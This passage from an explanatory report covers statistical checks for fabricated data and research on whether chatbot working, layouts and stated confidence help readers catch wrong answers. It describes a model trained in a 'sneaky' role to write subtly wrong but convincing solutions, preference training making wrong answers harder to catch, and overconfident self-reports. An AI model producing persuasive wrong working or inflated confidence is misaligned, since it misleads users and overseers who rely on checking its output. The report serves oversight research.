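| Anchoring: too many high p-values (sex differences) | 0.50 | 12 of 39 | 6 of 36 |
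| Anchoring: spreads too similar, as planned | 0.54 | 39 of 39 | 36 of 36 |
| Anchoring: spreads too similar, revised method | 0.83 | 9 of 39 | 0 of 36 |
| Anchoring: effects too large | 0.73–0.76 | – | – |
| Stroop: first digits of averages | 0.02–0.04 | 28 of 28 | 21 of 21 |
| Stroop: last digits | 0.38–0.51 | At most 2 of 28 | At most 2 of 21 |
| Stroop: spreads too similar | 1.00 | 28 of 28 | 21 of 21 |
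| Stroop: effects too large | 0.98 | – | – |

Benford's law did worse than chance at telling invented average response times from genuine ones, because the genuine averages departed from it even more. Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen had predicted in *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication*, their published plan for the Stroop study, that the law would not help with response times. The team was more surprised that participants had spread the last digits of their invented data about as evenly as real data do.

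The best clue was that people invented effects that were too large. In the Stroop study, only three of the 28 invented effects fell within the range of the genuine ones. In the anchoring study, this clue seemed to work less well on the 11 participants who had used random number generators. But 11 is too few for a firm conclusion, and the Stroop study showed no such difference.

Comparing spreads separated the invented and genuine Stroop data perfectly, but the usual threshold for a statistical test would have flagged every genuine set as suspect. The method can therefore rank data sets by how suspicious they look, but choosing a cutoff requires genuine data on the same question, which are rare. Published results are a poor substitute because journals prefer large effects, so genuine published effects also tend to be too large. The revised method in the anchoring study avoided false alarms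 but caught only 9 of 39 invented data sets, and the team devised it after seeing the planned version fail.

As with discrepancies in trial reports, most flags could be wrong outside the laboratory, where invented data are rarer. Hartgerink calculates that if 2% of data sets are invented, and a test catches them all but also flags 5% of the rest, only 29% of its flags would be correct. The thesis then puts false detections at about one in three, but the 29% figure means they would be about seven in ten. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, a 2019 report on the same two studies, advises against applying such methods widely or automatically.

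Hartgerink's team couldn't test GRIM on these data. Crone (2025), in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, tested it on real cases by comparing 70 psychology articles retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 similar articles. Not every article had suitable figures for every test.

| | Retracted articles | Comparison articles |
|---|---|---|
| Means that failed GRIM | 2.0% | 1.5% |
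| Mean and standard deviation pairs that failed GRIMMER | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| p-values with a minor error, by statcheck | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| p-values with a gross error, by statcheck | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Articles with too many high p-values | 0% | 3.1% |
| Median effect size | 0.95 | 0.57 |

GRIM and GRIMMER barely distinguished the two groups, and statcheck found fewer errors in the retracted articles. Crone suggests that people who fake data may take more care over their figures. A simpler explanation may be enough, since analysing invented ratings with ordinary software produces means, standard deviations and p-values that are consistent with each other.

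Crone often had to guess group sizes for the GRIM test by dividing the total sample by the number of groups, and thinks this may have hidden some errors. But a wrong guess would more often make a correct mean fail than an incorrect mean pass, so guessing doesn't easily explain why 98% of means passed.

Effect size again worked best. The figures in the last row are differences between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. In 19 of the 36 retracted articles with enough data, the effects were significantly larger than in their comparison articles. Crone did not measure how often this test would flag a genuine article. Many of the retracted articles may be by the psychologist Diederik Stapel, who fabricated data for dozens of studies. If so, the result partly reflects his way of fabricating data.

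### What a pass proves

Passing a check shows that the figures are consistent in the way it tests, but how reassuring that is depends on where the errors come from. Suppose 5% of the products in a report are wrong, half because of random slips in the multiplication and half because someone multiplied the wrong numbers. Checking remainders after division by 9 and 11 would catch all but about 1 in 99 of the slips but none of the wrong inputs. About 2.6% of the products that pass would still be wrong. Further checks on the multiplication could hardly reduce that figure, so the reader would have to check the inputs against their source.

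The checks also miss a badly chosen method. An average can pass GRIM even if the researchers should have excluded half the people in it, and a p-value can match its test statistic even if they ran the wrong test.

Passing GRIM also doesn't show that any data exist. To invent a mean that passes for 28 people on a scale from 1 to 7, someone can pick any whole number from 28 to 196 and divide it by 28. Even a mean invented without doing this has a 28% chance of passing. The individual ratings would be better evidence that somebody collected them, but people can invent those too, as some of the trial records sent to *Anaesthesia* showed.

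## Does reading the working help people catch a chatbot's wrong answer?

Reading a chatbot's *working*, the steps or explanation that come with an answer, does not reliably help people catch its mistakes. In some experiments, seeing the working made readers more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Working helps most when it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the problem again.

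Chatbots usually explain a sum in steps, so their users have more to check than the students with the rigged calculator, who saw only a number, but a single wrong step is easy to overlook. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example written by a model that the researchers had trained to make subtle mistakes. Two flatmates want to paint rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet and split the cost. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution correctly adds up the areas to get 1,150 square feet, but then divides by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three and concludes that each person pays $100 instead of $75.

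The steps are right, but 1,150 ÷ 400 is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each person should pay $75. Readers can find the error by noticing that three gallons cover 1,200 square feet, but they may well miss it if they only follow the argument.

### Measuring whether working helps

One way to test whether working helps people is to show it to them and count how many answers they correctly identify as right or wrong. But that count depends heavily on how often the chatbot is right. If 90% of its answers are right, someone who accepts them all without reading the working scores 90%.

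In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) proposed balanced verifiability, a measure that avoids this problem. A judge, either a person or an AI model, first decides whether an answer is right from only the question and the answer. That decision puts the answer into one of four groups. A judge then decides with the working visible, and each group's score is the share of its answers judged correctly this time.

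| Group of answers | What good working should do | Score for accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, accepted without the working | Expose the error | 0 |
| Wrong, rejected without the working | Leave the error visible | 0 |
| Right, rejected without the working | Show that the answer is right | 1 |
| Right, accepted without the working | Raise no false doubts | 1 |
| Average | | 0.5 |

Balanced verifiability is the unweighted average of the four scores, however many answers each group contains. Someone who accepts every answer therefore gets 0.5, even when the chatbot is right 90% of the time. Rejecting every answer also gives 0.5, and tossing a coin gives 0.5 on average.

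Grouping the answers by the first decision stops easy problems from dominating the score, since a judge needs no working to reject 2 + 2 = 5. With equal weights, however, the score doesn't predict how many errors a reader will let through in practice, which also depends on how common errors are.

### Nineteen students and forty problems

Zhu and colleagues tested people on 40 competition mathematics problems, each with an answer from an AI model. Half the answers were wrong. Nineteen university students each judged eight answers with the working shown and eight without, and never saw the same problem twice. They had up to four minutes per problem and could not use a calculator, scratch paper or any other tool.

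The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without the working and 80.9% with it. This doesn't establish that the working does harm, because 19 students making eight judgments each gives only 152 judgments per condition, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from 11 percentage points worse to 6 points better. Detecting a real difference of 2.7 points would take roughly 3,000 judgments per condition. The data may also be slightly incomplete. Each student had 17 items, including one attention check, so there should have been 323 answers, but the paper reports 306, a difference of exactly one student's session.

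The 83.6% accuracy is surprisingly high, since a bare answer to a competition problem gives a reader little to judge and always accepting would have scored about 50%. The students probably solved many of the problems in their heads, which is independent recomputation and would have left them little use for the chatbot's working.

The researchers had also screened the students with a short test in which they judged AI answers with written working and looked for the faulty step. This test may have excluded people who are easily misled by written working. The study is weak evidence about the many people who turn to a chatbot because they can't solve a problem themselves.

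Three small AI models judged the same 40 answers. When they had to reply immediately, they were right 55.0% of the time without the working and 84.8% with it. When they could write out their own reasoning first, they reached 85.0% without the working. This suggests that the working helps a judge who hasn't thought about the problem but adds little for one who has. However, the researchers chose the problems so that an AI model's immediate judgments would be wrong for half of them, which guaranteed a low starting score and exaggerates the improvement.

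Zhu and colleagues used AI judges for the rest of their experiments. When the working was visible, these judges' agreement with the students was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the agreement was only moderate, the results from AI judges suggest how people might respond to working but don't establish it.

### Working can make any answer easier to accept

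Better evidence that explanations affect people's judgment comes from a task that didn't involve numbers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people to decide whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. About half were trained tutors, and the researchers recruited the others online. An AI model gave a verdict on each piece of praise, sometimes with written reasons, and 4 of every 20 verdicts were wrong.

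Written reasons increased *overreliance*, which means accepting a wrong output. When the AI was wrong, tutors made the same mistake 66% of the time if it gave only a verdict and 75% of the time if it also gave written reasons. For online participants, the figures were 76% and 80%. People working without the AI also misjudged just over half of these cases, so not all of these mistakes came from following it.

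The reasons also made people less likely to reject a correct verdict. Tutors rejected 21% of correct verdicts when they saw only the verdict and 16% when they also saw the reasons. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not change significantly. Participants also took longer, and tutors spent about ten seconds per case instead of six. In signal detection terms, the reasons made people more willing to accept a verdict but no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

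AI judges can react to working in a similar way. According to *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of the answers to a set of factual questions, although only 23.2% were right, and it accepted even more after reading the reasoning. Weak judges also accepted more answers when the set contained a balance of right and wrong ones. The paper's explanation is that reasoning built on an early mistake can still be coherent.

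The same experiments show why a balanced measure is useful. On easy school problems, where about 94% of the answers were right, some weak judges accepted nearly everything after seeing the reasoning. This made them look more accurate, even though they had become less critical.

### What preference training does to wrong answers

Developers often train a chatbot on pairs of responses so that it learns to write more like the preferred one in each pair. Zhu and colleagues measured how this *preference training* affected the written working of Tulu 3.1, a small, freely available model. The table shows the AI judges' scores for its answers to school mathematics problems.

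| Group of answers | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, accepted without the working | 0.717 | 0.602 |
| Wrong, rejected without the working | 0.872 | 0.824 |
| Right, rejected without the working | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| Right, accepted without the working | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| Balanced verifiability | 0.854 | 0.823 |

Wrong answers were harder to catch after preference training. Among those that had fooled a judge who saw only the answer, reading the working exposed 71.7% before the training and 60.2% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training makes all of a model's writing more fluent, which removes clues that something is wrong.

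They tested two models on four sets of questions each. In all eight comparisons, judges who read the working after preference training accepted more of the wrong answers they had rejected without it, and more of the right answers they had doubted. Balanced verifiability rose in six comparisons and fell in two. Preference training therefore seems to make working more persuasive whether the answer is right or wrong, much as the written reasons did in the tutoring study.

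The drop from 0.717 to 0.602 was the largest of the eight for that group of answers, and the measurement is noisy. For the final version of Tulu on school mathematics, different tables in the paper list this score as 0.656, 0.506 and 0.424, a wider spread than the drop. The wrong answers before and after training were also different. A better model gets fewer questions wrong, and those are probably the harder ones, where errors are harder to see.

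Preference training made judges less likely to catch each error, but it also cut the share of wrong answers from 34.1% to 17.8%, so more errors didn't necessarily get through. Even if every wrong answer belonged to the group that is hardest to catch, the judges would have missed errors in 34.1% × (1 − 0.717) = 9.7% of all answers before the training and 17.8% × (1 − 0.602) = 7.1% after it.

### Do more accurate models write working that is easier to check?

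More accurate models often scored lower on balanced verifiability. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on school mathematics. The four most accurate were right 93% to 98% of the time and scored 0.57 to 0.65, while the other three were right 75% to 88% of the time and scored 0.76 to 0.80. The difference came almost entirely from wrong answers. For example, of the wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3 that a judge had accepted without the working, adding the working exposed only 7%.

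One exception was Llama 4 Maverick on competition problems, where it was right 90% of the time and had the highest score of the seven models, 0.833.

The scores of the most accurate models also depend on very few errors. The researchers drew 200 questions from each test, and a model that is right 98% of the time gets only about four of them wrong. (One model's accuracy is given as 97.8%, which is impossible for 200 single answers because 97.8% of 200 is not a whole number, the same check the GRIM test uses. They presumably collected several answers per question.) The judges were small models too, and may have been unable to find a stronger model's mistakes however clearly it wrote. Many human readers are in the same position. All of these models are now well out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about any current chatbot.

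### Rewriting the working

Rewriting the working more clearly did not reliably help in tests by Zhu and colleagues. They had a model rewrite the working of three small models as numbered steps, in a more formal and precise style, or in a shorter version without repetition, while keeping the answers the same. On school mathematics, every rewrite lowered balanced verifiability for every model, by up to 0.080. On competition problems, the changes were small and went in both directions. Adding hedges to a model's least confident answers also made little difference.

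A different kind of rewrite worked better. A model compared the answer with several other answers to the same question, then rewrote the working to point out where they disagreed and which steps might be wrong. This raised balanced verifiability by 0.024 to 0.083 for all three models on both kinds of mathematics problem. Most of the gain came from wrong answers.

Reading the working didn't consistently help people catch wrong answers to factual questions. For those questions, the researchers had a stronger model check each claim and added a visible note wherever it found an error or could not confirm the claim. Scores rose by 0.026 to 0.086.

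Both successful methods give the reader new information, much as a second opinion would, while changing the style of the working does not. A chatbot user can get some of the same benefit by asking the question again in several new conversations and comparing the numbers. If the numbers differ, at least one is wrong. Matching numbers are less conclusive, because a model can repeat its mistake.

### Can a better layout help people find errors?

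Experiments with AI judges can't show whether colours or diagrams would help a person check working, because an AI judge reads the working as plain text. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested this with 125 students at two American universities. Each student judged whether solutions to ten school mathematics problems were correct and, if one wasn't, said which step was wrong.

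The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four layouts. The first was ordinary text, the second divided the text into steps with coloured highlights, the third presented the steps as lines of simple code, and the fourth drew them as a graph, with arrows leading from the numbers in the question to the answer. The last three also showed the question and a summary of its numbers next to the solution, and let students move through the steps with buttons.

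| Layout | Judged correctly | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, each with a different type of error, such as a missing step or a mistaken unit conversion. A student who marked everything as incorrect would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but say a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions and tired the students out.

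The imbalance makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret, but they set limits on the detection rate. An accuracy of 73.5% means an average of 7.35 correct judgments out of ten. Students with plain text therefore caught between 6.35 of the nine wrong solutions (71%), if they always recognised the one sound solution, and 7.35 (82%), if they never did. The same calculation for the graph gives 84% to 95%. The graph group caught more errors on average, but some of the improvement could have come from greater suspicion of every solution. With only one sound solution per student, the experiment is a poor test of false alarms.

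The figures for locating the faulty step are more convincing. The solutions had four to seven steps, so someone who rejected every solution and guessed which step was wrong would have been right only about 14% to 25% of the time. The improvement from 66.1% to 85.2% is much too large to explain by suspicion alone.

The experiment doesn't show which feature helped. The plain text lacked the arrows, the highlights and the summary of the question's numbers. The summary may have mattered most, because it makes it easy to check whether the working uses the right numbers. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three new layouts.

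The paper reports the same test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for accuracy, for locating the faulty step and for time, which a reader can notice without recalculating anything. Three different measures are very unlikely to give identical results. The repetition may be a copying slip, but a reader can't tell from it which of the three results is right, if any. The researchers also compared plain text with each of the other layouts separately, and those results differ between measures. They support the improvements in accuracy and in locating errors but not a difference in time.

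### When working makes checking cheap

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that AI explanations help in some experiments and not in others because an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the answer. Whether it faithfully describes how the AI reached the answer hardly matters for this purpose.

Their main example is a maze that an AI model claims has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the claim or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. This works even if the AI is often wrong, because the person only has to solve the mazes where the drawn route fails.

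Most explanations in the experiments they surveyed described a program's decision without letting people check whether it was right. For instance, a program that predicts whether a review is fake might highlight the words that influenced it most, but nobody can use those words to confirm that the review is fake.

Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies and compare how people and AI did together with how each did alone. The combination did better than either alone in all five tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the combination also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

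The pattern is a little too neat to take at face value. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results had come out, and whether an explanation allows verification is often a matter of judgment. They describe verifiability as a spectrum. The theory would be more convincing if people who didn't know the results had sorted the explanations.

Even so, it fits the later experiments well. Readers can't test the reasons given for calling a tutor's praise effective, and those reasons increased overreliance without improving accuracy. The layouts that helped students find faulty steps put the numbers from the question beside the solution. Readers can easily check the paint solution by testing the division, which only requires multiplying 400 by 3.

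A faulty step doesn't prove that the final number is wrong, just as a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution. A later mistake can cancel out the first. Working with no faulty steps can still leave something out, like the wall-building bid that was missing a crew member. But chatbot users have an advantage over most spreadsheet inspectors, because they wrote the question and can compare each number in the working with it.

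### Training models to write checkable solutions

If working helps only when people can check it, developers could train models to make it checkable. Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried this in 2024 with school mathematics problems. They first trained a model without this goal, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model began to solve each problem in several ways and eventually wrote largely unintelligible solutions, though the answers were still correct. People judging these solutions became slower and less accurate.

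Their remedy was a game between a large model and a much smaller one, called the verifier. The researchers first trained the verifier to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained the large model in two roles, rewarding it for solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct. Those solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The researchers then trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, and repeated the process over several rounds. The flawed paint calculation came from the sneaky role in a late round.

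The researchers had 75 people make 15,983 judgments, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. Each person saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions. People judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, they did about as well as they had with solutions from the model before this training, but the trained model got many more problems right. The game therefore prevented the usual loss of clarity but did not make solutions clearer than before. Because of the time limit, the results apply to hurried readers, and people with ten minutes and a calculator might have judged the unintelligible solutions more accurately.

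Training a model to write checkable solutions made it less accurate than training it only to be correct, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The model trained in the prover-verifier game got about 60% of the problems right, compared with about 80% for the one trained only to be correct, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026).

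Kim and Lee avoided this loss of accuracy by using one model to solve the problem and another, a translator, to rewrite the solution in a checkable form while keeping the answer. The translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals. A version of the older method reached only 22.3% with the same base model. But Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check, and they used Llama 2, a model from 2023. The translation is also written after the answer, so it may not describe how the first model reached it.

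Rewarding models only for correct answers has since become a standard way to train them to reason. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of this training on a small model, using 40 kinds of puzzle. They removed the final answer from the model's reasoning and gave the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. If the second model gave the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as sufficient. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass it with steps missing.

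After training, the model's reasoning was sufficient less often for 17 of the 40 kinds of puzzle. In a puzzle about rearranging a grid of numbers, for example, the model gave more correct answers, but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan without the intermediate grids. This probably happened because the model could learn many of the puzzles without written reasoning, so nothing in the training kept the steps complete. Adding a reward for sufficient reasoning fixed the problem without lowering accuracy. Showing the model a few good worked solutions before the main training also helped.

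Other evidence suggests that the most accurate models are not always the easiest to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 freely available models. They gave two weaker models the beginning of each piece, at various lengths, and measured how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. The reasoning of more accurate models tended to be slightly less helpful, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last for helpfulness, but Kimi K2 Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first.

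On mathematics and logic problems, helpfulness in this test also gave some indication of how well weak models could verify the reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues could not include the leading commercial models, whose developers release only summaries of the reasoning. Users of those chatbots also see only these summaries, which may be much tidier than the text that led to the answer.

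## Does a chatbot's stated confidence show which numbers to trust?

Someone who can't follow a chatbot's working can still ask how sure it is. Right answers tend to come with somewhat higher confidence than wrong ones, so the reply gives a rough idea of which answers to check first. But the confidence is usually too high, and many models give nearly the same percentage for every answer, which makes it hard to tell which ones to trust.

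### Three ways to get a confidence value from a model

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next fragment of text and then picking one. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D directly. Suppose these are 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and the remaining 0.20 belongs to other text. The model's confidence in A is then 0.40 divided by the four letters' total of 0.80, or 0.50.

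This works less well when the model must give a number without a list of options. The same value can appear as 0.5, .50 or ½, which splits the probability among them. For this reason, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, expected good calibration only when a model could see the options before choosing. For whole solutions, Zhu and colleagues averaged over every fragment, but one doubtful digit hardly changes an average over several hundred fragments.

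A simpler method is to ask the chatbot to state its confidence as a number. For example, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ended each multiple-choice question with a request for a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 meant complete certainty and 25 meant a random guess among four options. Anyone can do this in an ordinary chat. But the model generates the percentage the same way as the rest of its text, so the percentage may partly reflect how the request is worded.

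Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge their own answers:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A new prompt shows it the question and its proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.
3. Researchers read the probabilities of the two letters and rescale them to add up to 1. The share for "true" is the model's confidence.

Without examples in the prompt, the models in that study rated typical answers about 50% likely to be correct. Adding examples improved their calibration. Showing a model several of its other attempts at the same question also helped it judge short answers, but helped less with long solutions to school mathematics problems.

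Chatbots don't normally display word probabilities, and some companies withhold them from researchers too. Most users can therefore judge a chatbot's confidence only from the wording of its reply and any percentage they ask it for.

### Results on numerical questions

Recent tests on mathematics show that a stated percentage can reveal little about which answers to trust. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports averages over three sets of problems, from school arithmetic to competition questions. The table's figures for Qwen3-8B are averages over eight sets, from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

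| Model | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.719 | 0.344 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.686 | 0.136 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.638 | 0.181 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.584 | 0.300 |

Claude Haiku 4.5's AUC is not far above 0.5, the value expected from guessing. All four models are small or inexpensive, so the strongest current models may do better.

Stated confidence is hard to use partly because models state so few different values. When Wang and colleagues gave three small models a large set of mathematics problems, fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and wrong answers clustered at the same high values as right ones. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.527 to 0.683 for other small models, but these came from the 3% to 13% of responses with confidence below the top of the scale. If 97 of 100 numbers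 have the same stated confidence, a reader can't use it to decide which of the 97 to check.

Near-constant confidence also makes calibration depend on how hard the questions are. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), one model got 89% of answers right on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with a calibration error of 0.048. On the much harder AIME 2026, it got 28.8% right, with a calibration error of 0.571. If all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence on AIME was about 86% (0.288 + 0.571). In that case, it gave roughly the same percentage on both tests and looked well calibrated on MATH-500 only because that percentage was close to its accuracy there.

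Developers can train models to state better confidence percentages by rewarding high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. Wang and colleagues found that one such method raised Qwen3-8B's AUC from 0.72 to 0.82 and cut its calibration error from 0.34 to 0.14. But this kind of training can reinforce only the values a model already produces, so a model that almost never writes "40%" has few chances to learn when 40% would be right.

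They therefore started with examples that covered the whole scale. For each problem, they collected 50 answers and set each answer's target halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 were right, a right answer had a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. With this extra step, the AUC reached 0.86 and the calibration error fell to 0.09.

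Larger models do better on some calculations. ConfidenceBench includes 50 mathematics questions in which one slip gives a believable wrong answer. In one, the model must multiply the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and round the result to the nearest whole number. The digit is 4, which gives 85, but rounding √867 to 29.445 first changes the digit to 5 and the answer to 107. Nearly all of the 15 models were accurate and well calibrated on these questions, though Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did badly on both measures.

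*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) also reports fairly low calibration errors for Claude Sonnet 4.6, between 0.025 and 0.075 on three sets of tasks. The model's AUC varied more, from 0.67 to 0.85. Discrimination can be impossible to measure for the most accurate models. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) gives no AUC for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on one set of medical exam questions because the two models made too few errors.

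Even a strong model's confidence estimates can be far too high on problems at the edge of its ability, yet still rank those problems usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chances of settling open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62% for the 87 conjectures in the main analysis, but it settled only nine (10%). The estimates still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUC of 0.714 (chance is 0.5). The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. These were forecasts about proofs, not ratings of finished numerical answers.

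### Ranges that are too narrow

A chatbot can also express its confidence in an estimate as a range. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked three small models for ranges with a 99% chance of containing the answer to questions about orders of magnitude. On average, the ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini for ranges with 90% confidence, the ranges contained the answer 63% of the time. Asking for 99% confidence raised that to only 64%. Ranges that the researchers built from the model's word probabilities contained the answer 85% and 90% of the time, respectively.

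Some of the misses may be errors in the answer key. One sample question asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the key gives 10¹³. The state's area is about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 19 millimetres wide, so the answer is over 3 × 10¹⁴, more than 30 times the key's figure. But errors in the key probably don't explain most of the misses, since the ranges built from word probabilities contained the key's answer far more often.

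### Does the model's confidence reach the reader?

A model's internal confidence may be informative even if its written answers don't reflect it. Steyvers and colleagues tested how much of this confidence readers pick up, using 301 adults in the United States. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions in ten subjects, including high-school physics and world history, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers measured the first two models' confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters, and GPT-4o mini's with the true-or-false method. They chose questions that covered a range from low to high confidence, 350 for each of the first two models and 336 for GPT-4o mini.

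In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the models' default explanations. Each read 40 questions with the model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right, without seeing the model's internal confidence. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers varied the wording.

| | Model's internal confidence | Readers, default wording | Readers, matched wording |
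|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| AUC, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUC, GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default wording, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated them fairly well. Readers also had larger calibration errors than the models, mainly because they overestimated the answers' accuracy. But for GPT-4o mini, the difference was only 0.024.

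The choice of questions probably exaggerates this overconfidence. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment, because the researchers deliberately included more doubtful answers. Even participants who knew the model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

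### Varying the wording and the length

The other 179 participants saw explanations in nine styles. The researchers had each model write that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, and combined each wording with a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the statements of confidence without an explanation had about nine.

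Readers trusted an answer more when its wording was more confident or its explanation was longer. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the statistical analysis favoured no difference. The longer explanations couldn't have made the answers more accurate, because the model had chosen its answer before it wrote them.

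Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of wording that reflects the model's internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "not sure" with low confidence. Compared with default wording, matched wording narrowed the calibration gap between readers and model by 71% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2. Readers of GPT-4o mini's answers were better calibrated than the model. The gap in AUC narrowed by 65% for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o mini.

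These figures are probably somewhat too favorable. No participant saw only matched explanations, and the researchers chose the cutoffs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all the cutoffs they tried gives an AUC of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203, both still better than with the default wording. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models reworded their default explanations, had similar results.

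The instructions may also have changed the content, not just the tone. When told to write briefly that it was not sure of A, the correct answer to a physics question, GPT-3.5 added that the correct answer was D.

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also picked their own answers, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Matched wording didn't make their answers more accurate, probably because doubting an answer about physics doesn't help someone much if they don't know the right one. Doubt could be more useful with a sum, which the reader can redo, but the study didn't test this.

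### Why hedging did little in a later experiment

Zhu and colleagues had much less success with hedging. They ranked the responses of three small models by confidence, using average word probability, a stated score from 0 to 1 and the probability of "true". They then had the least confident responses rewritten to sound unsure without changing the answers, and varied the share rewritten from none to all. AI judges decided whether each answer was right, and the researchers scored the results on balanced verifiability, which gives equal weight to catching wrong answers and accepting right ones.

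Hedging every response worked about as well as hedging only the least confident ones. The best choice was usually to hedge all of the responses or none, and the gain over no hedging was usually below 0.02. If the wrong answers had been the ones with low confidence, hedging only some of the responses should have worked best.

The type of question can't fully explain why the two studies differ. Zhu and colleagues included competition mathematics, but both studies also used questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

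A weaker confidence signal may be part of the reason. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their measures couldn't identify which responses to hedge, but another of their experiments shows that the measures contained some information about which answers were correct. They had Tulu 3.1 answer each competition problem five times and kept the answer with the highest probability of "true". This raised accuracy to 53%, from 45% for a random pick. Choosing by stated confidence was less reliable, as it raised accuracy by about five percentage points for Tulu but lowered it by three for Llama 3.1.

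Another difference is that Steyvers's participants gave percentages, while the AI judges could only answer yes or no. A hedge that lowers a reader's confidence in a wrong answer from 90% to 65% can improve the AUC even though the reader would still answer yes. When Steyvers's participants had to commit to an answer, matched wording didn't help them either, so the two studies agree more than they appear to. People may also react to tone differently from AI judges, but neither study gave the same hedged text to both.

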